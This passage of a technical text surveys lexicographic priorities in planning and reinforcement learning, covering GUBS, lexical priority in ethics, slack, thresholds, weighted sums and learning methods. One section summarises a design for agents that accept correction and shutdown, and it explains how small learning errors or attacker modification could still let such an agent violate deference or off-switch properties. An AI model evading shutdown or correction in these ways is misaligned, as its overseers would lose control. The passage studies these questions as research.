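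Suppose that $u(C) = e^{-C/1{,}000{,}000}$ and that failed runs go on accumulating costs forever, so that their utility is 0. The two routes to the mill then have these expected utilities:

| $K_g$ | Chance 0.9001, cost 1,000,000 | Chance 0.9000, cost 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| 1,000 | 900.43 | 900.90 |
| 10,000 | 9,001.33 | 9,000.90 |

The agent takes the cheap route for the first two values of $K_g$ and the expensive one for the third. In general, GUBS can prefer a policy with goal probability $P'$ to one with a higher probability $P$ only if

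$$\frac{P'}{P} > \frac{K_g}{U_{\max} - U_{\min} + K_g}.$$

For these two routes, any $K_g$ of 9,000 or more makes the agent choose the higher chance of success regardless of cost. No single $K_g$ does this in every problem, because another problem can always have a smaller difference in probability. A designer therefore has to decide how much a chance of success is worth. The designer can still guarantee, without knowing the problem in advance, that every successful run ranks above every failed one.

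Freire and Delgado tested the GUBS criterion on a river five cells wide and 100 long, where using the bridge costs 201. An agent following the goal-first rule always takes the bridge. With $K_g = 1$, the GUBS agent took it only when the current was strongest, and its chance of success stayed above 0.96 at all three current strengths.

The best action under GUBS can depend on how much the agent has already spent. Since $u$ is bounded, further spending eventually hardly lowers utility. With the exponential $u$ above and $K_g = 2$, an agent that has spent nothing takes the cheap route, but one that has already spent 8 million would pay the extra million for the extra 0.0001. Freire and colleagues prove that, for exponential $u$, there is a level of spending beyond which the agent maximises its goal probability first and uses cost only to break ties. So this version of GUBS reinstates the strict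 order for agents that have already spent a lot, which is hard to justify unless additional costs matter less to them.

It also makes planning harder, because the policy needs an entry for each combination of state and money spent. Freire and colleagues give an exact algorithm for the exponential case and four approximate methods that need less memory. Crispino, Freire and Delgado, in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion*, instead estimate action values from simulated runs.

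### When the second criterion is never used

If the first criterion varies continuously, exact ties on it almost never occur. Suppose the success probabilities of two routes depend on the weather, the road's condition and the cart's age, and each can fall anywhere between 0.8 and 0.9. The chance that they are exactly equal is zero, so an agent with ten criteria in strict order behaves as if it had only the first. Even if the agent rounds both probabilities to four decimal places, they agree only about once in a thousand cases.

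A real planner usually has to estimate the probabilities, and errors in the estimates can determine what it chooses. Suppose both routes to the mill actually succeed with probability 0.9, so that the planner should take the one that costs 10. If it estimates each probability from 10,000 simulated runs, the two estimates are equal only about 1% of the time. Otherwise it takes the route with the higher estimate, so on about half its trips it takes the route that costs 1,000,000, which is no more likely to succeed. It would need about 69 million runs per route to distinguish a true probability of 0.9001 from one of 0.9000 with 97.5% reliability.

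Exact calculation does not help if the inputs are estimates. The algorithm by Freire and colleagues keeps only the actions whose computed goal probability exactly equals the highest. An error in the ninth decimal place of a transition probability can therefore make it discard the lower-cost action. Allowing some slack in goal probability would avoid this.

The second criterion does matter when the agent can't affect the first. A traveller who has crossed the only dangerous ford may have several routes that are certain to reach the mill. These routes tie at a probability of exactly 1, so the traveller chooses the one with the lowest cost. In a problem without dead ends, all policies that are certain to reach the goal tie, so the goal-first rule reduces to ordinary cost minimisation.

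Ties are also common when the first criterion takes only a few values, as with a pass-or-fail inspection. The safety-first grid had this kind of tie, but only because its description was simplified. Two real roads are unlikely to be exactly equally safe. Strict priority is therefore more workable when the first criterion is naturally coarse than when a modeller has made it coarse by leaving out small differences.

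### Lives and headaches

Moral philosophers discuss the same issue in terms of duties. One requirement has lexical priority over another if violating it once is worse than violating the other any number of times. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith (2025) traces the term to John Rawls and gives an older example from the jurist Thomas Starkie. In 1824, Starkie held that it is always wrong to deliberately convict an innocent person, however many guilty people the same policy would convict. The usual example in recent debates is that no number of mild headaches can outweigh a life.

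Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in 2006, and Michael Huemer in 2010, that such views run into trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose someone expresses the priority of life by giving a death infinite negative utility. A doctor has to choose among three drugs for a disease that is fatal if untreated. All three cure it, but they cause a fatal reaction with probabilities of 1 in 5, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 million. Multiplying negative infinity by any of these probabilities gives negative infinity, so the three drugs tie with each other and with no treatment. Every choice then counts as permissible, which Chad Lee-Stronach calls the problem of permissiveness.

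The problem of risk arises when a short drive to the pharmacy to treat a friend's headache carries a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone. If any chance of a death outweighs any number of headaches, the drive is wrong, even if it would relieve a billion headaches. Yet most people regularly accept such risks, and few think they are acting wrongly.

Setting a threshold below which a risk of death is acceptable leads to the problem of agglomeration. With a threshold of 1 in 5 million, one drive to the pharmacy is permissible because its risk is about 1 in 10 million. A plan to make three such drives is not, because its risk is about 3 in 10 million. Someone who considers the drives one at a time can therefore carry out a plan that the same principle forbids.

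One could avoid infinite utilities by letting each additional headache count for less. If one headache has utility −1, two have −1.5, three have −1.75 and so on, the total never reaches −2. A death with utility −2 is then worse than any number of headaches, but a tiny risk of death is not. This has the same structure as GUBS, with a bounded scale for the lesser harm and a larger fixed amount for the greater one. Martin Smith objects that this gives some people's wellbeing less weight than others', since the third person's headache counts for only a quarter as much as the first person's. With these numbers, it would also be right to risk a death with probability 0.49 to spare one person a headache. A more gradual decline would fix that problem but would still treat people unequally.

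### Ignoring small risks

In 2018, Lee-Stronach proposed using lists of utilities, like Hausner's, instead of infinite numbers. A death has the utility $(-1, 0)$ and a headache has $(0, -1)$. The three drugs get $(-0.2, 0)$, $(-0.01, 0)$ and $(-10^{-7}, 0)$, and no treatment gets $(-1, 0)$. The doctor should now choose the third drug, which solves the problem of permissiveness. Two deaths also become worse than one. But the drive, at $(-10^{-7}, 0)$, is still worse than any number of headaches.

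Lee-Stronach therefore leaves outcomes with very low probabilities out of the model. Martin Smith keeps them in the model but lets the agent ignore them when it calculates expected values, by removing every outcome below the threshold and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The agent can then ignore the risk of a fatal accident on the way to the pharmacy, so the drive is worth (0, 0), which is better than leaving the friend with a headache at (0, −1). Smith concludes only that the agent may drive, not that it must.

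An agent should keep the outcomes it ignores in its model, because their probabilities can rise when it learns something. Suppose a traveller thinks that a bridge is sound with probability 0.99, closed for repairs with probability 0.0099, and about to collapse with probability 0.0001. If she ignores outcomes with a probability below 0.001, she ignores the collapse. If she then learns that the bridge isn't sound, the probability of collapse rises to 0.01, and she should take it into account, which she couldn't do if she had deleted it from the model.

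A more serious problem is that the result depends on how the agent describes the outcomes. Suppose 10 of the 10 million identical-looking pills in a pile are poisonous and the rest are painkillers, and someone with a threshold of 1 in 5 million is considering giving a friend a random pill for a headache.

| Way of dividing the outcomes | Chance of each poisonous outcome | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
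| One outcome for poison, one for painkiller | 1 in a million | Giving the pill is wrong |
| Ten outcomes for poison, one for painkiller | 1 in 10 million | Giving the pill is permissible |
| One outcome for every pill | 1 in 10 million | No expected value, because nothing is left to average |

Grouping equally bad outcomes solves this when the ten ways to die are equally bad, since they become one outcome with a probability of 1 in a million, but it fails when they differ in severity. Suppose the first poisonous pill would kill one person, the second two people, and so on up to ten. The agent then has to separate the outcomes, so each again falls below the threshold, and giving the pill becomes permissible because more people might die.

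Lee-Stronach suggests comparing each outcome's probability with that of the most likely outcome instead of with a fixed threshold, so that at least one outcome always remains. Which outcomes the agent may ignore still depends on how they are described. If each pill is a separate outcome, they are all equally likely and the agent ignores none of them. If all the painkillers count as a single outcome, each poisonous pill is about 10 million times less likely than that outcome, and the agent may ignore it.

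A threshold for ignoring small risks also doesn't help the planner choose between the two routes to the mill. Their chances of failure, 0.0999 and 0.1000, differ only slightly, but neither is small enough to ignore.

### Abnormal outcomes instead of improbable ones

Smith's own proposal is to ignore outcomes that are abnormal enough, even if they aren't the least probable. An outcome is abnormal to the extent that it would need a special explanation. If a sober driver in a well-maintained car has a fatal accident on a short trip, something unusual must have happened, such as a brake failure. If someone takes a random pill from a pile that contains poisonous ones and gets one of those, no special explanation is needed.

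He gives each outcome a degree of abnormality, $\text{ab}$, which is 0 for normal outcomes and higher for those that need more explanation. Probabilities of separate outcomes add up, but for abnormality

$$\text{ab}(X \text{ or } Y) = \min\{\text{ab}(X), \text{ab}(Y)\},$$

because explaining either outcome is enough to explain why one of them happened. Dividing an outcome into parts therefore always leaves at least one part as normal as the whole. The agent can no longer make a risk disappear by dividing it finely enough, and it can never end up ignoring everything. Some results can still change as the description becomes more detailed, but Smith proves that they eventually settle.

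Every pill is an equally normal result of a random choice, so the agent can't ignore any of them. Giving the pill is wrong with 10 poisonous pills in 10 million, and it would still be wrong with one in a billion. A one-in-a-billion risk is a hundred times smaller than the risk of the drive, which Smith allows. People who think that the size of a risk matters more than its explanation will find this hard to accept.

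Smith leaves open another objection, that an outcome can be both abnormal and quite probable. Suppose someone plans 10 million drives, each with an independent 1 in 10 million chance of a fatal accident. If the individual accidents are equally abnormal, then by the minimum rule, at least one fatal accident across the whole plan is as abnormal as a fatal accident on a single drive. The agent may therefore ignore it. This avoids the agglomeration problem, because the whole plan is permissible if each drive is, but the chance of at least one fatal accident is about 63%. Smith notes that the threshold could be more demanding when the stakes are high, and that his rule permits people to ignore such outcomes but doesn't require it, but the rule would still permit the planner to disregard a death that will probably happen.

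### How this differs from fanaticism

In decision theory, fanaticism means giving arbitrarily great weight to arbitrarily small probabilities if the stakes are high enough. An agent that maximises expected utility is fanatical if its utilities have no upper or lower limit. It would give up a guaranteed good for a one in a trillion chance of something sufficiently better. Strict priority leads to similar choices. The goal-first planner prefers a one in a trillion chance of success at enormous cost to a zero-cost option with no chance of success.

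Under ordinary expected utility, a less likely harm must be worse to outweigh the same benefit. If a death is as bad as a million headaches, a 1 in 10 million risk of death is as bad as a tenth of a headache, so driving to relieve one headache is worthwhile. The drive would be wrong only if the possible accident were worse than 10 million headaches. An agent that gives life strict priority refuses the drive even when only one life is at risk, and it would still refuse if the risk were one in a trillion.

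Limiting all utilities to between 0 and 1 keeps an agent that maximizes expected utility from being fanatical, because changing the probabilities by one in a trillion then can't change expected utility by more than one in a trillion. Limiting each number in a lexicographic list to the same range has no such effect, because even the smallest difference in the first number still outweighs any difference in the second.

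An agent can also be fanatical within its first priority. If the first number counts deaths, a 1 in 10 million chance of killing 20 million people is two expected deaths, so the agent would let one person die for certain to avoid it. Ignoring risks below 1 in 5 million would reverse that choice, but the agent could also ignore 10 separate risks of this size, even though their combined probability is 1 in a million.

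## Slack, thresholds and large weights as substitutes for strict priority

A planner that follows strict priorities can pay almost a million to raise its probability of success by 0.0001, which few designers want. It also almost never uses its second criterion, because exact ties on the first are rare.

Designers relax strict priority in three main ways. They can let the planner give up a little of the first criterion (slack), treat all values of that criterion above some level as equally good (a threshold), or add the criteria together with a large weight on the first. Unlike strict priority, each method requires the designer to choose a number.

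### Slack at each decision

In *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) plan routes for a car that can steer itself on main roads. When the driver is alert, travel time comes first, with a slack of 10 seconds so that the planner can favour roads where the car steers itself. When the driver is tired, avoiding fatigue comes first.

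Their algorithm, lexicographic value iteration, starts with ordinary value iteration on the first criterion. In each state, it then keeps only the actions whose Q-value is within a small allowance $\eta_1$ of the best. It runs value iteration on the second criterion using those actions, and continues in this way down the list. If $A_i(s)$ is the set of actions still available in state $s$ for criterion $i$, then

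$$A_{i+1}(s) = \Big\{a \in A_i(s) : \max_{a' \in A_i(s)} Q_i(s,a') - Q_i(s,a) \le \eta_i\Big\}.$$

With every $\eta_i$ at zero, this is strict priority.

A designer usually wants to limit the total loss to some $\delta$ rather than limit the loss at each decision. If the planner loses at most $\eta$ at each step, its total loss is at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$, as with near-ties. Wray and colleagues therefore set $\eta = (1-\gamma)\delta$, which keeps the total loss within $\delta$.

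Suppose the mill's crank A gives a reward of 1 per turn, while crank B gives no reward but is easier on the operator's back, which is the second criterion. With $\gamma = 0.9$, always turning A is worth 10. Turning B once and then returning to A is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, a loss of 1. If the designer allows a total loss of 1, the allowance per decision is 0.1, so the planner never turns B, even though turning it once would stay within the total. If the designer skips this conversion and allows a loss of 1 at every decision, B is acceptable on every turn, and the planner may turn B forever and lose all 10.

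Luis Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein criticised the per-decision method later in 2015 because, as Miura and colleagues restate it, its policies can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy within the total slack. In the crank example, the planner would refuse one turn of B however much it was worth on the second criterion. Pineda and colleagues also thought that larger allowances per decision could be useful in practice, although these larger allowances void the guarantee.

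Alternatively, the planner can apply the slack to the whole plan. It finds the lowest possible first cost from the starting state, adds the slack to get a limit, and minimises the second cost under that limit. It does the same for each later cost, keeping all the earlier limits. This gives the best policy for a total slack, but the policy may have to randomise. In an example by Miura and colleagues, one route to the goal costs 0 on the first criterion and 1 on the second, and another costs 1 on the first and 0 on the second. With a slack of 0.3, the planner should take the second route with probability 0.3, which lowers the second cost to 0.7. Without randomising, it can only take the first route. Finding the best policy that doesn't randomise is also NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

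Miura and colleagues compared the two kinds of slack on a search-and-rescue task with costs for time and fuel. As they increased the slack per decision, the costs jumped suddenly. A slack on the total let the planner balance them more finely. Their search method also avoids examining most states. On one simulated racetrack, a standard linear program used all 74,636 states and took 362 seconds, while the fastest version of the search generated 3,766 states and took 23 seconds.

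Adding slack can make some lower-priority criteria worse. Suppose plan X has costs (0, 5, 0) and plan Y has costs (1, 0, 9), listed in priority order. With no slack, the planner picks X. With a slack of 1 on the first cost only, it picks Y because Y has the lower second cost, and the third cost rises from 0 to 9. Miura and colleagues saw such fluctuations in their experiments.

### Why pairwise slack can produce a cycle

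Applying slack each time the planner compares two options can produce cyclic preferences. Under this rule, the option with the higher first value wins if the first values differ by more than the slack, and otherwise the option with the higher second value wins. Suppose the slack is 0.6 and the options are A = (10, 1), B = (9.5, 2) and C = (9, 3), where higher is better. B beats A and C beats B, because the first values in each pair differ by only 0.5, but A beats C because their first values differ by 1.

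| Pair | Gap on the first value | Deciding criterion | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 0.5 | second | B |
| B and C | 0.5 | second | C |
| A and C | 1.0 | first | A |

B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, so there is no best option. The cycle arises because two gaps, each small enough to ignore, add up to a gap that is too large to ignore. A program that goes through a list and keeps the winner so far ends with C if the order is A, B, C, but with A if the order is B, C, A. An agent that would pay a small fee for each improvement could pay three times and end up with the option it started with.

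No value function can represent a cycle, because A would need a lower value than B, B a lower value than C, and C a lower value than A. Measuring slack from the best available option removes the cycle, and Wray and colleagues do this in each state.

| Available options | Best first value | Options within 0.6 of it | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 10 | A, B | B |
| B, C | 9.5 | B, C | C |

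The planner now always has a choice, but removing A switches that choice from B to C. Anyone who controls the list of options can therefore steer the planner by adding or removing an option it will never choose. For example, a road builder who wants travellers to take B instead of C only has to open A.

The same problem can arise over time. Suppose the planner decides at noon to take B, but A closes at one o'clock and the planner recalculates. It now takes C and ends up 1.0 below the original best value, although its slack is only 0.6. If the best remaining option kept closing and the next was always 0.5 lower, the loss could grow without limit. The planner can prevent this by measuring slack from the original 10, so that anything below 9.4 remains unacceptable.

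### Thresholds

A threshold fixes the acceptable level in advance. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, use a journey to explain how this differs from slack. A slack might allow the traveller to be at most 20% slower than the fastest possible trip, while a threshold might require arrival within 30 minutes. The planner lowers any first value above the threshold to the threshold itself, then compares the lists lexicographically. With a threshold of 9.4, A becomes (9.4, 1), B becomes (9.4, 2) and C becomes (9, 3). The ranking is B, then A, then C, and removing A leaves B ahead of C.

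If no option reaches the threshold, the planner gets as close as it can. A car might have thresholds for safety, traffic rules and comfort, in that order of priority. As Tercan notes in *Solving MDPs with Thresholded Lexicographic Ordering Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), traffic sometimes makes it impossible to meet all three, as when another driver ignores the car's right of way. The priorities then determine which threshold the car misses.

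However, thresholds violate independence. B ranks above A, but suppose the planner gets its chosen option only with probability 1/2 and otherwise gets (0, 0). Its expected values are then (5, 0.5) for A and (4.75, 1) for B. Both first values are below 9.4, so A ranks higher. The ranking of A and B therefore depends on what would happen if the planner got neither, and a Q-value computed from the present state leaves that out.

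Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári introduced thresholds to reinforcement learning in 1998. Their method learns a separate Q-value for each criterion and caps it at that criterion's threshold $\tau_i$:

$$\hat Q_i(s,a) = \min\Big(\tau_i,\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\big[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a' \in A_i(s')} \hat Q_i(s',a')\big]\Big).$$

Here $A_i(s')$ contains only the actions acceptable on every higher criterion. Tercan and Prabhu point out that the Bellman equation doesn't hold for thresholded preferences, so the method loses the guarantees of ordinary Q-learning even though its formula looks like the Bellman equation.

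Peter Vamplew and colleagues found in 2011 that the method fails when the agent receives rewards before the end of the task, because it doesn't count what the agent has already collected. Suppose the threshold is a total of 10 and a traveller already has 6. An easy road adds 5 and a hard road adds 8. Both bring the total above 10, so the traveller should take the easy road. But the Q-values are 5 and 8, both below 10, so the method picks the hard road. The usual remedy is to include the amount collected so far in the state, which creates many more states. Tercan enlarges the state in a similar way for some tasks with two criteria.

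Tercan and Prabhu describe another failure, in a maze where the agent's first priority is to reach a goal and its second is to avoid bad tiles. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and $\gamma = 0.9$. The direct route takes two moves and crosses a bad tile, for a discounted return of 9. A route that avoids bad tiles takes four moves, for a return of 7.29. If the threshold is 10, only the final move onto the goal meets it, so everywhere else the agent maximises the first criterion and crosses the bad tile.

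Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because it also lowers the cap. At a threshold of 7.29, the final move is worth 7.29 and any earlier move at most $0.9 \times 7.29$, or about 6.56, which is still below the threshold. Measuring slack from the best action, with uncapped Q-values, fails for a different reason. The slack must be at least $9 - 7.29 = 1.71$ to allow the first step of the clean route. That much slack also allows walking into a wall, because the agent could still take the direct route afterwards, for $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$. Walking into the wall touches no bad tile, so it ties with starting on the clean route, and the agent may never leave its starting position. Tercan and Prabhu conclude that using the same threshold or slack in every state either makes the agent ignore the second criterion or fails to guarantee that it reaches the goal. They suspect that earlier experiments missed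 this because the second criterion in those experiments was to save time, which pushes the agent towards the goal anyway.

### When a large weight is large enough

A weighted sum gives each option a single number, so it satisfies all four axioms of expected utility and works with ordinary planning methods. Let the planner maximise $W u_1 + u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are an option's values on the two criteria. Suppose that first values are either equal or differ by at least 0.01, and that second values never differ by more than 100. An option that is better on the first criterion gains at least $0.01W$ there and loses at most 100 on the second. It always wins if

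$$0.01\,W > 100, \quad\text{that is,}\quad W > 10{,}000.$$

If $W$ is exactly 10,000, the two options tie in the worst case. If $W$ is 9,000, the option that is better on the first criterion can lose by 10. If the options are equal on the first criterion, $W$ cancels and the second criterion decides. In general, $W$ must exceed the range of the second criterion divided by the smallest nonzero gap on the first.

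The minimum gap on the first criterion has to hold between the values of whole policies, not just between single rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a difference of 0.01 that arrives after 50 steps adds only about 0.00005 to the present value, so the weight has to be about 1.9 million to match an immediate gain of 100 on the second criterion. Uncertainty also shrinks the gap. With a weight of 20,000, a difference of 0.01 on the first criterion is worth 200, but if it matters only with probability 0.4, it is worth 80, and a certain gain of 100 on the second criterion outweighs it.

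In a finite MDP with discounting, some finite weight is large enough to reproduce strict priority, because there are finitely many deterministic policies and therefore a smallest nonzero gap between their values on the higher-priority objective. But the designer has to know that gap to choose the weight, and a weight that works for one problem may be too small for the next, as with the constant $K_g$ in GUBS.

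A single set of weights also can't reproduce priorities that change from state to state. Wray and colleagues prove this with a four-state example in which the first criterion has priority in two states and the second in the other two. One pair of states needs weights of 1/3 and 2/3 together with a suitable tie-breaking rule, and the other pair needs the same weights reversed. Lexicographic value iteration, which allows priorities to vary by state, was not much slower in their tests. On a road map of Boston with 2,764 states, it took about 11,500 seconds, compared with 10,600 for a weighted sum.

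Large weights also magnify errors. Suppose each estimate of the first value can be wrong by 0.002, and the second criterion has a range of 100 points. A true gap of 0.01 in the first value may then look like 0.006, so the weight has to exceed $100/0.006$, or about 16,700. At this weight, two options that tie on the first value may appear to differ by 0.004, which counts for about 67 points and outweighs any smaller difference on the second criterion. A smaller weight would give the second criterion more influence but would no longer protect the first.

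A programmer can avoid large weights by adding the second score only if the option passes a test on the first, but a negative second score can then leave a passing option with a lower total than a failing one. Suppose an option that passes gets 10 plus a second score between −50 and 50, and an option that fails gets 0. An option that passes with a second score of −30 totals −20, so the agent does better by failing. Shifting the second score to run from 0 to 100 fixes this without changing the ranking of the options that pass.

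### Learning methods

A learning program rarely sees an exact tie, because its Q-values are estimates. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, therefore keep as candidates all actions whose Q-values are within a small tolerance of the best. They prove that the program still learns a strictly lexicographic policy if the tolerance is smaller than the gap between the Q-values of any two actions. Read literally, this condition can't hold when two actions tie, which is when the lower criteria matter, so it makes sense only for actions whose values differ. Even then, the designer usually can't know the smallest gap in advance. For larger tolerances, Skalse and colleagues show that the eventual loss on each of the first two criteria is at most the tolerance divided by $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a tolerance of 0.001 allows a loss of up to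 0.1.

They also give a version that adjusts a policy directly instead of learning Q-values. It improves the first criterion quickly and the second more slowly, and requires the first to stay within a small tolerance of the level it has reached. A Lagrange multiplier enforces this requirement by acting as a weight on the first criterion. The weight rises while the policy falls short and drops towards zero when the policy does better than required, so the designer doesn't have to calculate a sufficient weight. Both versions aim for a safe policy at the end of training but don't guarantee safety during it.

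*LexiSafe* avoids unsafe training by learning only from existing data. Yang and colleagues first train a policy to minimise the expected safety cost, giving more weight to actions in the data that led to lower costs. They then train the same policy to maximise reward. Throughout, the policy must stay close to the one that produced the data, because the data say little about unfamiliar actions. In the reward phase, a multiplier $\lambda$ penalises safety costs above a budget $\kappa$:

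$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \nu\,(C - \kappa)\},$$

where $C$ is the policy's cost and $\nu$ is the size of the adjustment. With a budget of 1 and $\nu = 0.1$, a cost of 3 raises the multiplier by 0.2, and a cost of 0.5 lowers it by 0.05. This prevents the policy from forgetting what it learned about safety.

The budget makes the order a threshold, although Yang and colleagues describe it as strict. Suppose one policy has a safety cost of 0.2 and a reward of 5, while another has a cost of 0.9 and a reward of 50. Strict priority selects the first, but a budget of 1 allows both, so the second is better because its reward is higher. Yang and colleagues report that their method had fewer safety violations and better task performance than constrained methods on a standard set of tests. They also derive bounds on how much data the method needs, including for a version with several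 ranked safety costs.

Tercan and Prabhu instead use gradients. The gradient of a criterion is the direction of change in the policy's parameters that improves that criterion fastest. Suppose the gradient for safety is (1, 0) and the gradient for speed is (−1, 1). Following the speed gradient would reduce safety. Removing the part that conflicts with safety leaves (0, 1), which improves speed without changing safety, at least for very small steps. Real steps are larger and could reduce safety, so the method tilts the direction slightly towards the safety gradient. A tilt of 2 degrees gives about (0.03, 0.96).

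The method improves the most important criterion that is still below its threshold and uses this projection to protect higher-priority criteria. Tercan and Prabhu tested it on mazes with two priority orders, and thresholded Q-learning failed completely under both. With their method, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time when avoiding bad tiles came first, and 4 of 10 did when reaching the goal came first. These are modest results for small mazes. In another task, with six criteria, the method succeeded only with a suitable tilt.

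Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) develop the projection idea further in *LPPG-RL*. At each update, their method considers all directions that don't reduce any task's performance and picks the one closest to the gradient of the lowest-priority task. General-purpose solvers are slow at this, so the method uses Dykstra's algorithm, which projects onto one constraint after another and keeps track of what each projection removed. Qiu and colleagues report that it is up to 20 times faster than those solvers, with an advantage when there are fewer than 100 tasks.

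If the tasks conflict enough, the only update that harms none of them is no change at all, and training stops. To prevent this, the method picks a random number $N$ at each update and considers only the top $N$ tasks. If it still finds no useful direction, it drops the lowest-priority task of these and tries again. With three tasks, at least a third of the updates therefore target the top one. Qiu and colleagues found that their method performed better and more stably on a two-dimensional navigation problem than the methods of Tercan and Prabhu and of Skalse and colleagues. Their guarantee still allows some loss on a high-priority task. It sets a lower bound on the change in each task's performance at every update, but a subtracted term that grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ can make that bound negative.

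### Weight gaps for agents that accept shutdown

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Aran Nayebi, 2025) uses fixed weights in a design for AI agents that accept correction and shutdown. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five separate scores, which are, from highest to lowest priority, deference to people, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and task reward. The weights are far enough apart that gains on lower-priority scores can't make up for a violation on a higher one. Task reward has to be bounded, because an unbounded reward could outweigh the other scores under any fixed weights. The low-impact score adapts attainable utility preservation to an agent that can't observe everything.

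The weights grow quickly with the number of levels. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 1 and a violation lowers its score by at least 0.01. Each weight must be more than 100 times the sum of the weights below it. If task reward has a weight of 1, low impact needs just over 100, truthfulness about 10,100, switch access about 1.02 million and deference about 103 million. Near 103 million, single-precision arithmetic can only represent multiples of 8, so adding the scores would lose every difference in task reward. A program can avoid this by comparing the five scores in order of priority instead of adding them.

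Nayebi first proves that the design works in a single round of the off-switch game, in which an agent can act, switch itself off or let a person decide. A further theorem covers many steps and agents that create other agents. If the agent learns each score with a small mean squared error and plans almost optimally, the probability of violating any of the safety properties stays below a bound, though violations remain possible. For example, a mean squared error of 0.0001 is compatible with an error of 1, the full range of a score, in one case out of 10,000. If those are the cases in which someone reaches for the switch, the small average error gives little reassurance.

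The theorems also assume that the agent keeps its scores. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent that an attacker has modified, whether it will ever violate the safety properties. An algorithm can efficiently check for violations within a limited number of steps.

### Penalties, constraints and strict priority compared

At the green square in the safety-first grid, the agent could go left, with a 0.10 risk of disaster and an expected reward of 2.7, or right, with a 0.19 risk and an expected reward of 32.4. Suppose another square has the same expected rewards but risks of 0.30 on the left and 0.39 on the right.

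| Method | Green square | Riskier square |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict priority for safety | left | left |
| Penalty of 400 × risk | left | left |
| Penalty of 300 × risk | right | right |
| Constraint: risk at most 0.20 | right | no solution |
| Threshold: risks up to 0.20 count as equal | right | left |
| Slack: up to 0.10 above the lowest risk | right | right |

At both squares, going right adds 0.09 to the risk and 29.7 to the reward, so the planner goes left if the penalty is above 330 per unit of risk. The penalty for a given increase in risk is the same however high the risk already is. If the reward on the right rose by 10, a planner with a penalty of 400 would go right as well. No fixed penalty can prevent this if rewards have no upper limit.

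A constraint and a threshold give the same result when some option meets the limit. When none does, the constrained planner has no plan, while the planner with a threshold takes the least risky option. Slack always leaves at least one option, but the risk it allows depends on the lowest risk attainable. If that were 0.80, slack would allow 0.90. Slack therefore suits a designer who knows how much safety to give up but not how much is attainable, and a threshold suits one who knows what level is good enough.

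Constraints, thresholds and slack also share a fault that a penalty does not have, because they ignore differences in risk within the permitted range and choose by reward alone. At the green square, a planner using any of the three would still go right for an extra reward of only 0.01, even though going right nearly doubles the risk. Adding a moderate penalty for risk below the limit corrects this. With a limit of 0.20 and a penalty of 10 per unit of risk, the planner goes right for an extra 29.7 but not for an extra 0.01, because the added risk carries a penalty of 0.9.

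## Ties that let an agent postpone or loop forever

Without discounting, an agent can take an action with the highest Q-value at every step and still earn nothing. Suppose there is one state with two actions. *Finish* pays 1 and ends the process, while *wait* pays 0 and changes nothing. The agent can finish whenever it likes, so the optimal value is 1, and

$$Q^*(\text{finish}) = 1, \qquad Q^*(\text{wait}) = 0 + V^* = 1.$$

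Waiting and finishing tie, so a policy that always waits is greedy, but it earns 0. No single wait is a mistake, since an agent that waits a thousand times and then finishes still earns 1.

The tie between the two cranks at the mill was harmless because the discounted reward still to come shrank towards zero. Here, the reward still to come stays at 1 for as long as the agent waits, so the tie-breaking rule determines what the agent earns.

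| Rule for the tie | Chance of ever finishing |
| --- | --- |
| Always finish | 1 |
| Always wait | 0 |
| Flip a fair coin at every step | 1 |
| Finish with probability 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16, and so on | 1/2 |

The last rule gives the agent some chance of finishing at every step, but the chances shrink so fast that the agent has a 50% chance of never finishing.

### Making waiting costly

A discount factor of 0.99 lowers the value of waiting to 0.99 but leaves the value of finishing at 1, so finishing is the only greedy action. Without discounting, a 1% chance of losing the opportunity during each wait has the same effect. Among Veinott's criteria, bias optimality rules out waiting forever, and the next criterion rules out waiting even once.

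However, the gap is only 0.01, so a planner that accepts any action within 0.01 of the best can still wait forever at $\gamma = 0.99$. The bound for near-ties allows a loss of $0.01/0.01 = 1$, which is everything the planner could have earned.

Discounting also fails to prevent postponement if the payment for finishing grows faster than discounting reduces it. If the payment rises by 2% with every wait and the discount factor is 0.99, each wait multiplies the payment's present value by $1.02 \times 0.99 = 1.0098$. Waiting once more is then strictly better than finishing at every step, so there is no best time to finish, and a tie-breaking rule can't help because the options are never tied.

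If the prize is bounded, discounting does stop the agent from postponing forever. Suppose the prize for finishing after $t$ waits is $1 - 2^{-t}$. Without discounting, waiting once more is always better. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent does best to finish after six waits, for a present value of about 0.93.

### Conserving and equalizing policies

A policy can fall short of the optimal value by choosing inferior actions or by never collecting a reward that remains available. The lecture notes *Thirfty and equalizing policies* (2023) separate these two losses for problems in which no reward is negative. Let $C_t$ be the expected discounted reward that policy $\pi$ collects in its first $t$ steps, and let $S_t$ be the state it has then reached. Define

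$$\Lambda^\pi = \lim_{t\to\infty}\Big(C_t + \gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(S_t)\big]\Big).$$

The total loss is then

$$V^* - V^\pi = (V^* - \Lambda^\pi) + (\Lambda^\pi - V^\pi),$$

and neither bracket can be negative.

The first bracket is the loss from inferior actions. It is zero exactly when the policy always takes actions with the highest Q-value, and such a policy is called conserving, or "thrifty". The second bracket is the limit of $\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(S_t)]$, the value that always remains to be collected. If it is zero, the policy is called equalizing. A policy is optimal if and only if it is both conserving and equalizing.

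Suppose the agent can also *settle*, which pays 0.7 and ends the process. Without discounting, the losses are:

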